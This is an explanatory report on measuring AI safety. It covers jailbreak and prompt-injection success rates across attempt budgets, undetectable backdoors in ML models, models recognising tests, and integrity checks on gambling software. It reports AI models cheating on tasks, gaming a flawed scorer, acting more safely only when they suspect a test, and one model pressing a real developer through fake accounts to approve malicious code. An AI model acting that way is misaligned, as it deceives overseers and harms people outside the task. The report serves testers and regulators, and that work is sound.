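Anthropic also rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken the earlier Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Both decisions may well be right, but in each case a developer was judging an attack on its own product, so an independent verdict would carry more weight.

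### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that ten in a row all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each of k attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts will fail against 63% of attackers who can each try 100 times.

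Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat gives results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. They fall well below what the formula predicts from the first attempt:

| Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The most likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times on one target probably has a hard one and should expect to fail again. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed on one target in five and never on the rest. The average success rate is again 20% per attempt, but ten attempts on the same target are no more likely to succeed than one.

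An attacker who studies each refusal can do better on later attempts. A single attempt doesn't reveal this improvement, so the tester has to measure success at several attempt budgets. VentureBeat reported that the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a computer's graphical interface, rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, and that safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

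Testers can measure the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of targets defeated at least once. One test of Fable 5.1 used prompt injection, in which a third party places hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors switched on, only 2.05% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%. The 45% matters more than the 2.05% if the attacker can retry freely, but less if the operator can notice and block repeated attempts.

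Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes. If 0.1% of agents obey it, the attacker compromises one agent on average, and no victim sees more than one attempt.

### Ordinary and adversarial results for the same systems

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, publishes the most direct comparison of how systems answer with and without a deliberate attack. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, grades how well systems avoid harmful answers. For the baseline of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons gives a text system 1,200 prompts from twelve risk categories, to represent a user who is not trying to defeat the safeguards. It then applies publicly known jailbreaks and has the same evaluators score the answers.

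MLCommons defines the Resilience Gap as the fall in a system's share of acceptable answers when it is attacked. If a system answers acceptably 97% of the time at baseline and 80% under attack, its gap is 17 percentage points. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack than on ordinary safety. For ordinary safety, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists three systems as "Very Good" and none as "Excellent". It withholds the systems' names, so buyers cannot use it to choose between them.

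The gap alone can mislead. A system that falls from 99% to 90% has a larger gap than one that falls from 70% to 65%, but it is much safer in both conditions. The baseline also isn't an expected rate for ordinary traffic, because it covers only prompts that touch on a risk, and most real requests don't.

Anthropic reports a similar baseline for Fable 5.1. Without any attack, the model helped with 5.33% of openly harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) and 0.47% when it had the system prompt from Anthropic's own chatbot. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

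That baseline concerns users who ask for something harmful. The system card's results for prompt injection, where the user is innocent, show how much the rate depends on the attacker:

| Attack on Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 15 | 1.0% |
| Trained attacker, 40 coding scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios |
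| Stronger trained attacker, same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios |
| Stronger trained attacker, with detectors on | 200 per scenario | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |

The fixed set contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions against other models, so nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. The trained attackers had practised on the 40 scenarios themselves. Detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

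Without the detectors, the stronger attacker succeeded only through a safety feature, a filter that sends possible hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests went to the older model, which was much easier to manipulate. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filter determined which requests it saw, so it might not have resisted the others. A tester who examined Fable 5.1 without the filter would have missed the weakness in the product that people use.

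An attack's success rate can also depend on whether it uses a single message or a longer conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models both ways. The success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% with conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. But for Nova Lite, it was about 35 percentage points lower with conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models, so neither test can substitute for the other.

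If attackers eventually defeat every system, their success rate no longer distinguishes between systems, but the effort they need still can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested by late 2025. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert time needed to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that, more broadly, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

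FAR.AI measured how many dollars it took to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical or cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

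All four models faced the same attacks, so the more than 240-fold gap is good evidence that some safeguards are much stronger than others. The dollar figures themselves depend on the definition of success. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests does not count as universal, although a criminal may need only one answer.

### Successful and failed attacks

A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the failure it caused, but it gives no upper limit. Gray Swan's first trained attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. A stronger version, given the same scenarios and number of attempts, succeeded in 90.93%. Both figures are for the model with extended reasoning on and detectors off. A regulator who had treated 2.68% as the worst case would have underestimated the stronger attacker's success rate by a factor of 34.

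The stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but it failed more often than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. So an elicited rate may show only which of two systems resisted one attacker better, not which is more robust in general.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety than clean tests drawn from ordinary use. The rule of three works only if later inputs come from the same source as the tests, but attackers look for methods that work, including ones that did not exist when the test took place.

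The public may also spend far more time attacking a model than any contractor does. If 10,000 people each spend an hour on a popular model, that is about 135 times the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent. If one of them succeeds and publishes the method, others can copy it in a few minutes. For this reason, when Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak, it considers how easily a criminal could obtain it, as well as how much it adds to their abilities, how many tasks it works on and how much effort it takes to use.

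Still, a failed attack by capable people is evidence that others with a similar budget are less likely to succeed. AISI's experts had needed several hours to defeat some of the better-protected models of 2025, so 74 hours without a universal jailbreak is encouraging, though the comparison is rough because the models, tasks and attackers were different.

An elicited rate can overstate the danger too. Anthropic describes its tests with trained attackers as deliberately permissive, because the attackers practise on the test scenarios and get 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts increase their chance of detection. These differences are a good reason not to treat 56.87% as a forecast of what Fable 5.1's users will experience. The result is still relevant, because some attackers can buy the same product and practise on it in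 private.

### Comparing results from different teams

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper draws on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences to argue that the rates sometimes measure different things, and sometimes are poor measurements of what the researchers wanted to know.

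The reported success rate of an attack depends on how attempts are counted. Suppose two teams attack the same system, which fails on 2% of independent attempts. One team reports the share of attempts that succeed, which is 2%. The other makes 50 attempts at each target and reports the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeds, which is 64%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only these figures will think the teams tested very different systems.

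The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose an automated judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful. A perfectly safe system would then appear to fail on 1% of single attempts. If the errors are independent, it would appear to fail at least once in 87% of attacks that make 200 attempts each. Someone therefore has to check each apparent success, especially when the attacker has many attempts.

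According to Fable 5.1's own system card, the model helped with 5.33% of openly harmful requests when nobody was attacking it. When Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek harmful or sensitive information, the attacker obtained something useful for only 2 of 200 queries, or 1%. These rates can't be compared directly, because the first test ran without the product's extra safeguards and the two tests used different requests and definitions of failure.

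The same model's score can change when the test changes. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the tests had started including cases where a filter passes the request to an older model. A customer comparing Opus 5's July score with a rival's September score could misjudge which model resists attacks better.

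A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Cisco found that switching on reasoning, so that the model works through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 points. Gray Swan discovered that it had left reasoning on in some of its earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking". Comparisons are most reliable when a single team attacks all the systems during the same period, with the same budget and judge, and publishes each system's settings. Even then, a better attacker may change the ranking.

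### The three metrics side by side

| | Expected rate | Worst-case bound | Elicited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How often, or how badly, does the system fail in a stated mix of uses? | What is the most harm that any input in a stated set can cause? | How often can an attacker with a stated budget cause a failure? |
| Main assumption | The tests resemble real use | The mathematical model is accurate, and the property captures the harm | Real attackers have no more skill, access or time than the testers |
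| Cost | Low for common failures, enormous for very rare ones | Low for a simple cap, high for complex software, and often out of reach for a language model's answers | Skilled work, which testers must repeat as attacks and systems change |
| How to game it | Choose easy inputs, or train on the test questions | Choose a small set of inputs or an undemanding property | Hire weak attackers, stop early, define success narrowly, or repair only the attacks in the test |
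| Harms it suits | Frequent, limited and accidental ones | Severe ones that ordinary software can control, such as payments | Misuse and sabotage by people who choose their inputs |

An elicited rate is probably the easiest of the three to game without anyone noticing, because a weak attack and a strong defence both produce a low number. One safeguard is to run the same attack on a system with known weaknesses. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new system is weak evidence that the new system is secure. FAR.AI's results include such a check, since the attacks that failed against two models succeeded with few resources against the other two.

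A single product may need more than one metric. For an agent that pays bills, a proof can establish a cap on the total loss, an expected rate can measure how often the agent pays the wrong amount, and an elicited rate can measure how often it accepts a forged invoice. If the cap is low enough, the elicited rate matters much less.

### When the rankings disagree

Suppose System A fails once in 10,000 ordinary uses and 2% of the time under a fixed attack. System B fails once in 100,000 ordinary uses and 60% of the time under the same attack. B's expected failure rate is a tenth of A's, but its elicited rate is 30 times A's. A worst-case bound cannot distinguish them, because both can fail.

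If all failures are equally harmful, the choice depends on the share of uses that are hostile. Writing h for that share, and supposing that each hostile use is one run of the fixed attack, the overall failure rates are

A: 0.0001 × (1 − h) + 0.02 × h

B: 0.00001 × (1 − h) + 0.6 × h

They are equal when h is about 1 in 6,400. Below that share B is safer, and above it A is safer:

| Hostile uses per million | Failures of A per million uses | Failures of B per million uses |
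|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 16 |
| 155 | 103 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 610 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 6,010 |

B is the better choice for a hospital that uses AI to summarise its own notes, if outsiders can rarely influence the text. Suppose the hospital processes 10 million notes a year and 100 of them contain an attack. A would make about 1,002 errors and B about 160. A regulator who looked only at the attack results would choose A, and patients would suffer more than 800 extra errors a year.

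A is better for an agent that reads email from strangers, because anyone can send it a hostile message. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, B fails about five times as often as A.

Severity can reverse the choice again. If a failure under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the break-even point moves from 1 hostile use in 6,400 to about 1 in 644,000. The hospital's rate of hostile use, 1 in 100,000, is above that new point, so it should prefer A. Giving ordinary rates more weight is therefore justified only if attacks are rare and each does limited harm.

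Neither system is good enough if an attacker wants instructions for a weapon and can keep trying. If A's 2% failure rate applies to each attempt and attempts are independent, A has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. B will almost certainly fail within ten. If the operator reliably blocks attackers after three attempts, A's chance of failing drops to about 6%, while B's is still 94%. A limit on attempts helps A much more, although attackers who can open new accounts may avoid it.

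Protection against misuse can also lead a model to refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. The system prompt on Anthropic's chatbot site reduced Fable 5.1's harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%. If such harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the prompt would cause about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful response it prevented. That would be well worth it if the harmful response would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if it would only have been rude.

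The share of hostile users can also change once people learn which systems are weak. FAR.AI expects attackers to try other models when one refuses them, so a published rate of 60% could draw them to B. If all failures are equally harmful, attacks at the hospital could become about 15 times as common before A became the better choice. A public chatbot might have a much smaller margin, because anyone who reads the result can start attacking it the same day.

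## Can a system pass because it behaves differently under test?

Expected rates and elicited rates both come from tests, so they describe real use only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. A manufacturer can make it behave differently by writing a rule that detects the test. Someone with access to a system can plant a hidden trigger, as Ron Harris and Eddie Tipton did. An AI model can also work out from context that it is probably in a test, even if nobody designed it to.

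### Volkswagen's defeat device

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses laboratory tests to check that new cars stay within emissions limits. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that recognised these tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software fully turned on the emissions controls only during tests. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

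A car's official emissions test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel barely moves. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and barometric pressure among the inputs to Volkswagen's software and states that these inputs precisely tracked the official procedure.

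Repeating the test would not have exposed the software, because the same conditions would have switched on the same controls. EPA also tested a few dozen cars a year at its own laboratory after production and found no problem. The first good evidence came in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars' emissions on the road. They found raised levels in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. EPA and California's regulator followed up, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

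A few road tests were enough to raise suspicion because the software weakened the controls in all normal driving. Similar spot checks would work badly against a trigger as rare as Tipton's, because someone who watched a handful of real draws would almost certainly have seen only unrigged ones.

A week after the violation notice, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might look for defeat devices by testing any vehicle under driving conditions likely in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles. California's Air Resources Board (CARB) announced enhanced tests for modern diesel cars. Software that detects a test only by its standard schedule of speeds would miss one with an unfamiliar schedule, but software that also checks the steering wheel might still detect that the car is on rollers. A measurement on a public road is therefore probably a stronger check than a new schedule in the same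 laboratory.

In November 2015, EPA accused the company of using a similar device in some 3.0-litre models from 2014 to 2016, which emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. The timing suggests that the new tests helped EPA find the device, though EPA doesn't credit them in its account. Volkswagen then told EPA that the device had been in all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009.

### Planted triggers in machine-learning models

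A backdoor is a hidden trigger in a machine-learning model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contains two mathematical results about whether a tester can find one in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

If a tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, a dishonest developer can give any classifier a backdoor that the tester has no realistic chance of detecting. The proof of this result assumes that the tester's computing power is limited and that a standard form of cryptography is secure. Cryptographers routinely rely on such security assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

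Random play could eventually have found the seven-bet signal in the Harris example. But if a trigger is as hard to guess as a 128-bit cryptographic key, a tester who tries a billion possibilities a second needs about 10²² years to try them all. No feasible number of clean tests makes it noticeably less likely that a system has such a trigger.

The other result is that, for certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to a tester who can also inspect the model's structure, weights and training data. The dishonest developer can use the agreed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. A supervisor would therefore have to check the source of those numbers too.

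The second result doesn't extend to large language models, so better inspection methods may still find backdoors in them. Neither proof implies that every backdoor is undetectable, since a careless attacker may plant one that tests reveal. But a certifier who takes sabotage seriously cannot rule it out by testing the finished model. They also need evidence about who trained it and who could have interfered.

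### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest measure is how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of new models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

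The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility. It doesn't show how often the model was convinced, or how often it then acted differently.

An earlier AISI study shows how much such a figure depends on how it is counted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the users and simulated the results of the assistants' actions. A third scanned the transcripts for any mention of a test, and people reviewed the passages it flagged. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Without reasoning, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%.

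The simulator could also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again if the model mentioned a test. If a tester counts only the final attempt, the model may appear unaware of the test even though it mentioned one earlier. Souly and colleagues therefore recorded awareness both in the final attempt alone and with every attempt counted, along with an average over all attempts.

These scenarios differ from the ones in the December test, so the rise to 96% doesn't cleanly measure how models have changed, but other evidence also points to an increase. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Training alone can produce the change. The testing company Apollo Research, in its talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*,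 reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run.

A model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contain this information, but the result doesn't show that the models use it.

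So it is hard to interpret a drop in how often models write that they suspect a test. Forkast reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may only write about its suspicions less. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网.

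### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model can flag that it may be under test and still behave as it would have otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found, across 37 open models, that detecting a test can diverge substantially from behaving differently in it. A high awareness rate is therefore not enough to show that a test is invalid.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied OpenAI agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

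They also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would obey in ordinary work. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it is.

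Behaving differently under test can also make a system look safer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a few days' work. But Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, while it did exploit a flawed scoring system in an ordinary programming task.

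Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. Investigators examined the internal activations behind each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the score doesn't measure the direction or size of the change. The audit would be too optimistic if awareness made the model more careful in all those transcripts, and too pessimistic if it made the model more reckless.

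A model may also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

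Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

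Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only when watched would produce the same result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible. Similarly, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo thought its tests could provide little evidence either way, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

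### Why more tests do not reduce the error

Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of real uses. Let fₛ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and fₙ its failure rate when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise the same, then

measured rate − real rate = (a − b) × (fₛ − fₙ)

For example, take a = 96%, b = 10%, fₛ = 1% and fₙ = 5%. The failure rate in tests is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5%, or 1.16%. In real use it is 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 5%, or 4.6%. The tests understate the failure rate by 3.44 percentage points.

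The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula. Running more of them reduces only the random error around 1.16%:

| Tests | Typical number of failures | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.6% to 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 116 | 1.0% to 1.4% |

The interval from 100 tests is wide enough to include the real rate of 4.6%, but the interval from 1,000 or more excludes it, so the extra tests make the tester more confident in a wrong answer. The rule of three has the same weakness, because its limit applies only to behaviour under test.

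A tester could analyse only the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion of being tested. If 4% of runs qualify, collecting 300 takes 7,500 runs, and 300 without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate without suspicion. But the model may have had suspicions it did not write down, and the tasks that arouse none may be the easy ones.

By the same formula, awareness causes no error if the model fails equally often whether or not it suspects a test, even at a 96% awareness rate. It also causes no error if the model is just as suspicious in real use as in testing.

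### Realistic tests, real use and model internals

Making tests more realistic brings a closer to b. A language model usually isn't told that it is being tested, but the content of the test can reveal it. Souly and colleagues found that simulated sessions often contained suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake results or users who did not act like real ones. They rebuilt their simulation to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, including its tools and its pattern of requests. They then showed models pairs of sessions, one simulated and one from real work at AISI, and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing.

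The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because an unusual, high-stakes request is itself a clue, however realistic the setting. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion is less of a problem, because the same request would also raise it in real use. That argument works if such requests do occur in real use. A model that has never had a real chance to sabotage research can reasonably treat every apparent chance as a test, and may be wrong the first time the chance is real.

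A tester can also start from real conversations. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" has a new model continue the openings of past user conversations, then grades the results for known kinds of bad behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company registered predictions of how often 20 such behaviours would occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the models showed about as much evaluation awareness in simulation as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. In eight of the 11 cases where a behaviour's frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a better estimate than the previous rate from real use.

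This is good evidence about common failures, and the closest equivalent to driving a car with measuring equipment on board. But OpenAI notes that the method captures only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. It therefore provides little evidence about very rare failures or new kinds of request.

Data collected after release avoids the question of whether the model recognises a test, because it comes from real use. But it arrives only after people have started to rely on the system, so the first sign of a severe failure may be the harm itself. This data is most useful for checking the tests. Hsu and Arnesen could tell their tests were too pessimistic only because they had comparable decisions from real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and real use directly.

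Examining a model's internals can reveal suspicion that does not appear in its output. Testers can also experiment more directly by using steering to weaken the model's internal representation of being in a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, that rise is an estimate of the difference between fₛ and fₙ. If the rate stays the same, awareness probably matters less, although the steering may not have removed all of it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against treating awareness as one thing to suppress, because a model may behave differently if it takes a test to be measuring its abilities rather than its safety.

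Such experiments need access to the weights or to tools that only the developer usually has. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without this access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people could lose control of a system. The developer could run the experiments itself, but then a regulator would have to trust the company for evidence that its product behaves as well unobserved as it does under test.

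## How do inspectors know that the running version is the certified one?

A test result applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. Wisconsin's lottery computer was no longer running the file that the security firm had verified, and comparing the two files' hashes would have revealed the difference.

A hash function calculates a short number from a file of any size, and always gives the same number for the same file. SHA-1, a widely used hash function, produces a 160-bit number, usually written as 40 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins 2fd4e1c6. Changing "dog" to "cog" changes the beginning to de9f2c7f. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never match by accident. An inspector therefore only has to compare the hash of the program in the machine with the one in the laboratory's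 report.

### Nevada's program checks

Nevada rewrote its rules for these checks in February 2026. The new rules took effect on 13 March and replaced several older documents, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026).

A slot machine must check its own programs, data and graphics whenever someone turns it on, resets it or opens its door. Before loading them, it compares their hashes with stored ones. If a control program fails the check, the machine must not run it. The machine must also search its rewritable storage for programs that should not be there, because adding a program doesn't change the hashes of the approved files.

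An inspector can ask for the hashes at any time. The machine must list each control program under the name used in its approval, so the inspector can find the right entry in the records.

Some games run partly on a central server, which must check its control programs at least every 24 hours and on demand. It must block any invalid program and display a warning. When the server sends new software to a machine, both the server and the machine must authenticate it. The machine can switch to a new control program only after it has been idle with no credits for at least 30 seconds.

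A daily check leaves gaps. Suppose someone installs a rigged program on the server for two hours and then restores the original. A check at a random time of day has a 1 in 12 chance of falling within those two hours, and the person can avoid a check at a known time altogether. The rule that two people must take part in administrator access helps here, as does the log of who changed which program, when and why. But the Nevada Gaming Control Board requires the server to keep that log for only 90 days. Investigators found Tipton's code years after the draw, when such a log could already have been deleted.

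These checks also rely on the machine's own report, which could be false. A rigged program could keep a copy of the approved file and report that copy's hash, much as Volkswagen's software lowered emissions for the test. The July draft of GLI-19 therefore requires a second verification method that doesn't depend on any software in the system. An inspector can also remove a machine's storage and read it on separate equipment, though someone could tamper with that equipment, as Ron Harris did.

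### What is wrong with SHA-1?

Some of Nevada's standards had gone several years without an update, and the industry considered them outdated, according to *Nevada regulators confirm sweeping revisions to technical standards will take effect next month* (Marquez, 2026). The rewritten standard still contains some old cryptography, since it requires on-demand checks to offer SHA-1 and HMAC SHA-1, a variant that mixes a key into the calculation.

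In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The attack took about 2⁶³ calculations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than trial and error would need. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin did the same with two files whose beginnings an attacker can choose freely, and estimated the cost at about $45,000. The US standards institute, NIST, wants SHA-1 out of use by the end of 2030.

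These attacks work only for someone who prepares both files. A dishonest manufacturer could write a clean program and a rigged one with the same hash, submit the clean one and ship the other. The clean file would have to contain some data that looks meaningless, but the manufacturer could hide it among the graphics.

An outsider trying to replace a program Nevada has already approved has a much harder task, because the replacement must match a hash that is already fixed. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-1. At a billion billion attempts a second, trial and error would take about 5 × 10²² years.

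HMAC SHA-1 also protects against the dishonest manufacturer if the inspector chooses a new key for each visit. The key changes the calculation from the start, so two files with the same plain SHA-1 hash will almost certainly give different results. The inspector then needs a copy of the approved file to calculate the correct result, and Nevada keeps one for every game program it has approved. For the automatic checks, a manufacturer can use a newer hash function, because the standard requires only a hash of at least 160 bits.

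A bigger weakness may be how a server protects its stored hashes. Nevada allows the server to protect them with a public/private key pair of only 512 bits. *Factoring as a Service* (Valenta et al., 2015) showed that anyone could break a 512-bit key for RSA, the best-known system of this kind, in about four hours with $75 of rented computing. If the manufacturer uses RSA, an insider who broke the key and got past the server's other protections could install a rigged program with a valid-looking hash, and the server's daily check would pass. An inspector who compared the program with the laboratory's report would still notice the change.

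### What does a matching hash prove?

A matching hash shows that the file is the one the laboratory examined, but not that the laboratory assessed it correctly. Every copy of the first faulty Game King program would have had the correct hash, and so would the later versions that inherited the bug.

The hash of a program may also leave out its settings. The Game King trick worked only where a casino had switched on Double Up, which a casino could do without changing the program. The GLI-19 draft therefore includes game and system configurations in the daily check, along with any database entries that directly affect how the system operates. GLI acknowledges that a laboratory may be unable to test every combination of options, so the laboratory must at least know which configuration the operator will use.

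### Which changes need new testing?

A hash changes completely whether a programmer has rewritten the payout rules or corrected a spelling mistake. Someone has to decide which changes matter.

In Nevada, whether a change needs approval depends mainly on which part of the game it affects. Any change to a control program counts as a modification, and the manufacturer needs written approval from the Board's chair before making it. Most changes to artwork and sound are exempt, and so is replacing one component with another that the state has already approved.

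The British Gambling Commission bases it on the effect of the change. A major update is one that may affect a game's fairness, for example by changing the RNG, the way its numbers become symbols, or the way the software applies the rules. An approved laboratory must retest the game. An operator can release a minor update after its own testing. The Gambling Commission gives examples:

| Change | Class | Reason |
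|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the lists of symbols so that the game runs faster | Major | The rules are the same, but the software applies them differently |
| Correct a bonus calculation in a rare situation | Major | The original program did not follow the game's rules |
| Use a new sound format for a phone update | Minor | The game's logic and mathematics are unchanged |
| Change the colour of a character's hat | Minor | Only the artwork changes |
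| Repair several display faults at once | Minor, but close to major | If in doubt, the operator should ask the original laboratory |

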